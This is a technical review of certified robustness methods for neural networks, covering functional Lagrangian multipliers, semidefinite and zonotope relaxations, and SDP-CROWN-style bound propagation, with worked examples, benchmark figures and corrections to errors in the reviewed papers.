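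The paper illustrates this with a problem that has one random step. $X_0$ has mean 0, variance 1 and values in $[-1, 1]$. Given $X_0$, $X_1$ follows a normal distribution with mean $X_0^2$ and variance 1, truncated to $[0, 1]$. The task is to find an upper bound on the expected value of $e^{-X_1}$. Ignoring the probabilities gives a bound of 1, the largest value of $e^{-x}$ on $[0, 1]$.

The paper reports a bound of about 0.37 with a linear multiplier, but this bound is not valid. The calculation uses $X_0^2$ as the mean of $X_1$, which is correct only before truncation. The conditions on $X_0$ force it to be $-1$ or 1, so $X_0^2 = 1$, but after truncation the mean of $X_1$ is about 0.540. The true expected value of $e^{-X_1}$ is $e^{-1/2} \approx 0.607$, well above 0.37.

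The corrected dual function is $\max_{0 \le x \le 1} [e^{-x} - \lambda(x)] + \mathbb{E}[\lambda(X_1)]$, and the best bounds are:

| Form of $\lambda(x)$ | What we need to know about $X_1$ | Best bound |
|---|---|---|
| $0$ | its range | 1 |
| $\theta x$ | its mean | 0.659 |
| $\theta x + \eta x^2$ | its mean and variance | 0.609 |
| $e^{-x}$ | the expected value we want to bound | 0.607 |

Two of the paper's three main results use linear multipliers. With linear multipliers, the hidden layers' inner problems depend only on the average weights, whereas ordinary bound propagation has to allow for the worst possible draw of the weights.

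One task was to detect images unlike the training data. A detector flags an image if the network's highest softmax probability is low. The AUC measures the detector's quality as the chance that it ranks a random unfamiliar image as more suspicious than a random familiar one. The attacker perturbs the unfamiliar images to make the network confident about them. For a dropout network trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against CIFAR-100, at a radius of 0.001, bound propagation guaranteed an AUC of at least 0%. The functional Lagrangian raised this guarantee to 29.5% and added 49 seconds to a median running time of 372 seconds. An attack brought the AUC down to 67.4%, so the true worst case lies between 29.5% and 67.4%. Random guessing has an AUC of 50%, so the guarantee does not show that the detector is useful.

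On MNIST, the method raised the share of images proved robust at a radius of 0.025 from 60.2% to 74.6% for a one-layer Bayesian network with 512 neurons. It took about 522 seconds, in addition to the 16 for bound propagation. The paper's formula for this rule swaps the two labels. It should require the expected probability of the wrong label minus that of the correct label to be at most zero. The experiments truncated each weight's distribution at three standard deviations to keep the activations bounded.

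The third result needed a nonlinear multiplier. Here the network was deterministic and the noise in the image was random, independent between pixels, with

$$\mathbb{E}[e^{t\omega}] \le e^{\sigma^2 t^2/2} \quad \text{for every } t.$$

The multiplier for the first layer was $\theta \cdot x + \exp(\gamma \cdot x + \kappa)$. The condition on the noise limits the expected value of the exponential, so the bound can account for independent noise in many pixels mostly cancelling out. A linear multiplier uses only the noise's mean. Bound propagation guaranteed an AUC of 5.4%, linear multipliers 5.6% and the exponential one 23.2%. The test used noise of at most 0.04 per pixel and $\sigma = 0.1$. By Hoeffding's lemma, zero-mean noise of that size also satisfies the condition with $\sigma = 0.04$, which might have given a better guarantee.

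As with ordinary multipliers, only the final evaluation of $g$ has to be exact or an overestimate. In the dropout experiments, the search used gradient ascent from two starting points on the softmax problem, and the final bound used the exact maximum, found by enumerating all cases.

If the network is deterministic and the distribution of the input is known, branch and bound can also bound probabilities. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2025) presents an algorithm that divides the input space into boxes and uses bound propagation to find those where the rule always holds or always fails. The total probability of the boxes where it always holds is a lower bound on the chance that the rule holds, and one minus the total probability of the boxes where it always fails is an upper bound. Splitting the remaining boxes brings the two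 bounds closer together. On an aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark, the algorithm took 21 seconds on average, compared with 33 minutes for an earlier tool. Boetius and colleagues leave out Bayesian networks because these usually have far more random weights than inputs, and the algorithm would have to divide up that much larger space.

### Quadratic constraints and eigenvalues

Quadratic multipliers are the next step up from linear ones. Raghunathan and colleagues had proposed verifying ReLU networks with a semidefinite program, which optimises over matrices that have no negative eigenvalues. Berrada and colleagues prove that quadratic multipliers give the same best bound as this program if a semidefinite relaxation handles the inner problems. Standard solvers could compute this bound only for small networks, but *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient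 semidefinite programming* (Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2020) extended it to convolutional networks.

Their starting point is that $y = \max(z, 0)$ is equivalent to three inequalities:

$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge z, \qquad y(y - z) \le 0.$$

The first two make both factors of the product nonnegative, so the third forces one of them to be zero. The limits on a neuron also become a quadratic constraint, $(x - \ell)(x - u) \le 0$. All of these are inequalities, so their multipliers must be nonnegative.

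In the two-ReLU network, write $t_k = y_k - z_k/2$. The third inequality then says that $t_k^2 \le z_k^2/4$, and adding the two neurons gives

$$t_1^2 + t_2^2 \;\le\; \frac{z_1^2 + z_2^2}{4} \;=\; \frac{x_1^2 + x_2^2}{2} \;\le\; 1.$$

So $t_1 + t_2 \le \sqrt2$, and the output $y_1 + y_2 = x_1 + t_1 + t_2$ is at most $1 + \sqrt2$, the same bound as for the best quadratic multiplier above. This bound is below 3 because it treats the neurons together. The sum $z_1^2 + z_2^2$ never exceeds 4, but the separate limits on $z_1$ and $z_2$ would allow 8.

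For a whole network, the Lagrangian is a quadratic polynomial in all the activations. Rescale these to $[-1, 1]$ and put them in one vector $v$ after a leading 1. The Lagrangian becomes $a + \tfrac12 v^\top M v$, where the multipliers determine the number $a$ and the matrix $M$. Maximising it exactly is hard, but an eigenvalue bounds it. Take any nonnegative vector $\kappa$, and let $e$ be the smallest eigenvalue of $\mathrm{diag}(\kappa) - M$, or zero if that eigenvalue is positive. Since no $v_i^2$ exceeds 1,

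$$\tfrac12 v^\top M v \;\le\; \tfrac12 \sum_i \kappa_i v_i^2 - \tfrac12\, e\, \|v\|^2 \;\le\; \tfrac12 \sum_i (\kappa_i - e).$$

The bound $a + \tfrac12 \sum_i (\kappa_i - e)$ is therefore valid at every step, and a subgradient method can lower it, resetting any negative multiplier to zero.

A program can estimate $e$ without storing $M$. The Lanczos algorithm needs only products of $M$ with vectors, and automatic differentiation computes each product with about as much work as a forward and a backward pass through the network. Memory use is proportional to the number of neurons $n$. Interior-point solvers, the usual choice for semidefinite programs, need memory proportional to $n^4$, or about 10 petabytes for 10,000 neurons. The Lanczos estimate of $e$ can be too high, which would make the bound too low, so the final evaluation uses a full eigendecomposition. This takes five minutes for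 a large convolutional network, compared with 0.2 seconds per iteration for Lanczos.

The gains are largest for networks that nobody trained to be verifiable. The table gives shares of 500 test images:

| Network and radius | Correct without an attack | Correct under attack | Proved, quadratic | Proved, linear program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional, 0.1 | 99.1% | 95.2% | 87.8% | 0.4% |
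| MNIST, trained with a linear programming bound, 0.1 | 92.8% | 81.2% | 80.2% | 79.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 10,000 activations, 2/255 | 74.2% | 53.0% | 39.6% | 5.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 20,000 activations, 2/255 | 80.3% | 64.0% | 32.8% | 2.2% |

A convolutional instance could take up to three hours on a graphics card. The gap between the share of inputs proved robust and the share that survived an attack also grew with network size, and Dathathri and colleagues found that it kept growing in preliminary tests on larger networks. Memory is no longer the obstacle for those larger networks, but the bounds are loose.

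The method also handles quadratic rules directly. One test required the squared error of a decoder, a network that reconstructs an image from a short code, to stay below a limit when an attacker perturbs the code. The quadratic bound certified half of the images at a perturbation of about 0.5, while interval arithmetic certified half only at about 0.01.

The earlier *Efficient Neural Network Verification with Exactness Characterization* (Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues, 2019) avoids computing eigenvalues. It makes each diagonal entry of the relevant matrices at least as large as the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. This property, diagonal dominance, guarantees that a symmetric matrix has no negative eigenvalues, but it is stricter than necessary, so the bounds are looser. On a small MNIST network trained against attacks, the method failed to verify 67% of images,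 compared with about 20% for the full semidefinite program and 78% for the linear program. It took 130 seconds per image on average, compared with 8,100 for the semidefinite program. It also ran on CIFAR-10 networks with 47,000 hidden units, where it left about six percentage points fewer images unverified than the linear program.

The 2019 paper also gives a condition under which the semidefinite relaxation is exact. Take a network with one hidden layer and an allowed input that is a local maximum of the violation. Let $g_i$ be the gradient with respect to input coordinate $i$, $s_j$ the distance of hidden neuron $j$'s input from zero, $c_j$ its output weight, and $\sigma$ the largest singular value of $W^0$. The relaxation gives the true maximum if every $s_j$ is positive and

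$$\frac{|g_i|}{\epsilon} \;\ge\; \sigma^2 \max_j \frac{\max(c_j, 0)}{2 s_j} \quad \text{for every } i.$$

Roughly, the network must be linear over a wide enough region around that input, and its output must depend on every input coordinate there. The two-ReLU network fails the second condition. At the worst-case input $(1, 0)$, the right-hand side is 1, but the gradient is $(2, 0)$ because the output does not depend on $x_2$ nearby. The relaxation gives 2.414 instead of 2.

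### Guarantees for one smooth hidden layer

The 2018 paper contains a different kind of guarantee, which limits the error of a bound before anyone computes it. Dvijotham and colleagues consider one hidden layer of smooth activations and inputs within Euclidean distance $\epsilon$ of $x^{nom}$. Up to a constant, the violation is

$$F(x) = \sum_i c_i\, h(W_i \cdot x + b_i).$$

Replace $F$ by its second-order Taylor expansion at $x^{nom}$. Maximising a quadratic over a single ball is a trust region problem, and its semidefinite relaxation is exact even if the quadratic is not concave. The result differs from the true maximum by at most

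$$\kappa\, \epsilon^3, \qquad \kappa = \frac16 \sum_i \eta_i\, |c_i|\, \|W_i\|_2^3,$$

where $\eta_i$ limits the size of the third derivative of neuron $i$'s activation. Adding $\kappa \epsilon^3$ to the result therefore gives a valid upper bound. For the sigmoid, $\eta_i = \tfrac18$. With 100 neurons whose $|c_i|$ and $\|W_i\|_2$ all equal 1, the error is at most 0.002 at a radius of 0.1, but the limit rises to about 2 at a radius of 1.

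The printed theorem leaves out the absolute value of $c_i$, so positive and negative terms could cancel and make $\kappa$ too small. The printed semidefinite program also limits the squared length of the perturbation to $\epsilon$ instead of $\epsilon^2$, which excludes some allowed inputs when the radius is above 1.

A second theorem covers very small radii, where a simple attack finds the global maximum. The attack repeats

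$$x \leftarrow x^{nom} + \epsilon\, \frac{\nabla F(x)}{\|\nabla F(x)\|_2}.$$

It converges to the worst input if $\epsilon < \nu/(2L)$, where $\nu$ is the length of the gradient at $x^{nom}$ and $L$ bounds how fast the gradient changes. Until it converges, its value is only a lower bound on the worst violation, whereas a dual iterate gives an upper bound at every step. Dvijotham and colleagues acknowledge that the assumptions of these theorems are too strong for most practical networks.

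### Tighter sets for the inner problems

Using smaller sets than boxes in the inner problems can also tighten the bounds while keeping the multipliers linear. *Zonotope Domains for Lagrangian Neural Network Verification* (Jordan, Hayase and colleagues, 2022) uses zonotopes, which keep some of the dependence between neurons. In the two-ReLU network, the possible values of $(z_1, z_2)$ form a diamond, which is a zonotope. With all multipliers at zero, the largest value of $\max(z_1, 0) + \max(z_2, 0)$ over the diamond is 2, so the bound is exact.

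The inner problem again becomes harder, because maximising a combination of linear terms and ReLUs over a zonotope is as hard as verifying a two-layer network. Jordan and colleagues therefore divide each layer's neurons into pairs and project the zonotope onto each pair. The maximum over a two-dimensional zonotope is at a corner, at a point where the boundary crosses an axis, or at the origin. A two-dimensional zonotope generated by $m$ line segments has at most $2m$ corners, which sorting finds quickly. For the final evaluation, the algorithm merges pairs in the last layer into groups of 20 neurons and solves these with mixed-integer programming. The mixed-integer solver can also stop early, provided the algorithm uses the solver's proven bound and not the best point found.

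On an MNIST network with 5,196 neurons, the version with pairs took 10.9 seconds on average and the version with larger groups took 23.1 seconds. Both gave tighter bounds than the linear program, which took 4.8 seconds. The linear program took 2,132 seconds when it also had to tighten the limits on every hidden neuron. Tightening those limits with Lagrangian decomposition and then bounding the output with zonotopes took 52 seconds. On a small convolutional network at a radius of 0.12, the zonotope method proved 52.6% of images robust, compared with 16.6% for decomposition alone. β-CROWN, which adds branch and bound, proved 72.7% and was faster.

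### Semidefinite bounds inside bound propagation

Even with the best solvers, full semidefinite relaxations remain impractical above about 10,000 neurons. Recent work therefore uses semidefinite programming to derive better linear bounds for a layer, then propagates them through the network. *SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this for attacks of limited Euclidean length. Ordinary bound propagation is unusually loose for these attacks because it encloses an $n$-dimensional ball in a box whose corners are $\sqrt n$ times as far from the centre as the ball's surface.

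The sum of 100 ReLUs whose inputs lie in a ball of radius 1 around zero is at most 10, reached when every input is 0.1. If each input is instead bounded separately between -1 and 1, the usual line above each ReLU is $(x + 1)/2$, and the offsets add up to 50. The linear part adds at most 5 over the ball, so the bound is 55. But the sum of the ReLUs exceeds $\sum_i x_i/2$ by exactly $\sum_i |x_i|/2$, which is at most 5 on the ball. A total offset of 5 is therefore enough, and it lowers the bound to the exact maximum of 10. SDP-CROWN computes such offsets from a formula with one additional nonnegative parameter per layer. Any nonnegative value of that parameter gives a valid bound, so an optimiser can adjust it along with the slopes.

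On a CIFAR-10 network with about 65,000 neurons and 2.47 million parameters, SDP-CROWN proved 63.5% of images robust, taking 73 seconds per image. α-CROWN proved 2.5%, and two verifiers that add branch and bound or cutting planes proved 5% and 6%. A simple bound, the product of the limits on how much each layer can stretch a perturbation, proved 47.5%, so this network was unusually favourable to methods based on Euclidean length.

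Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, explain that the 2025 method works well mainly on networks whose training limits this stretching. A weight matrix turns a ball into a tilted ellipsoid, which the 2025 method encloses in an ellipsoid aligned with the axes that can be far too wide in some directions. The new method keeps the tilted shape and optimises the slopes of the linear bounds for it. Keeping the shape requires a large semidefinite constraint, which the method replaces with scaled diagonal dominance, as the 2019 paper did. On five MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks trained without limits on stretching, the new method raised verified accuracy by 17 to 57.5 percentage points over the best earlier methods, and by 27 to 63.5 points with branch and bound.
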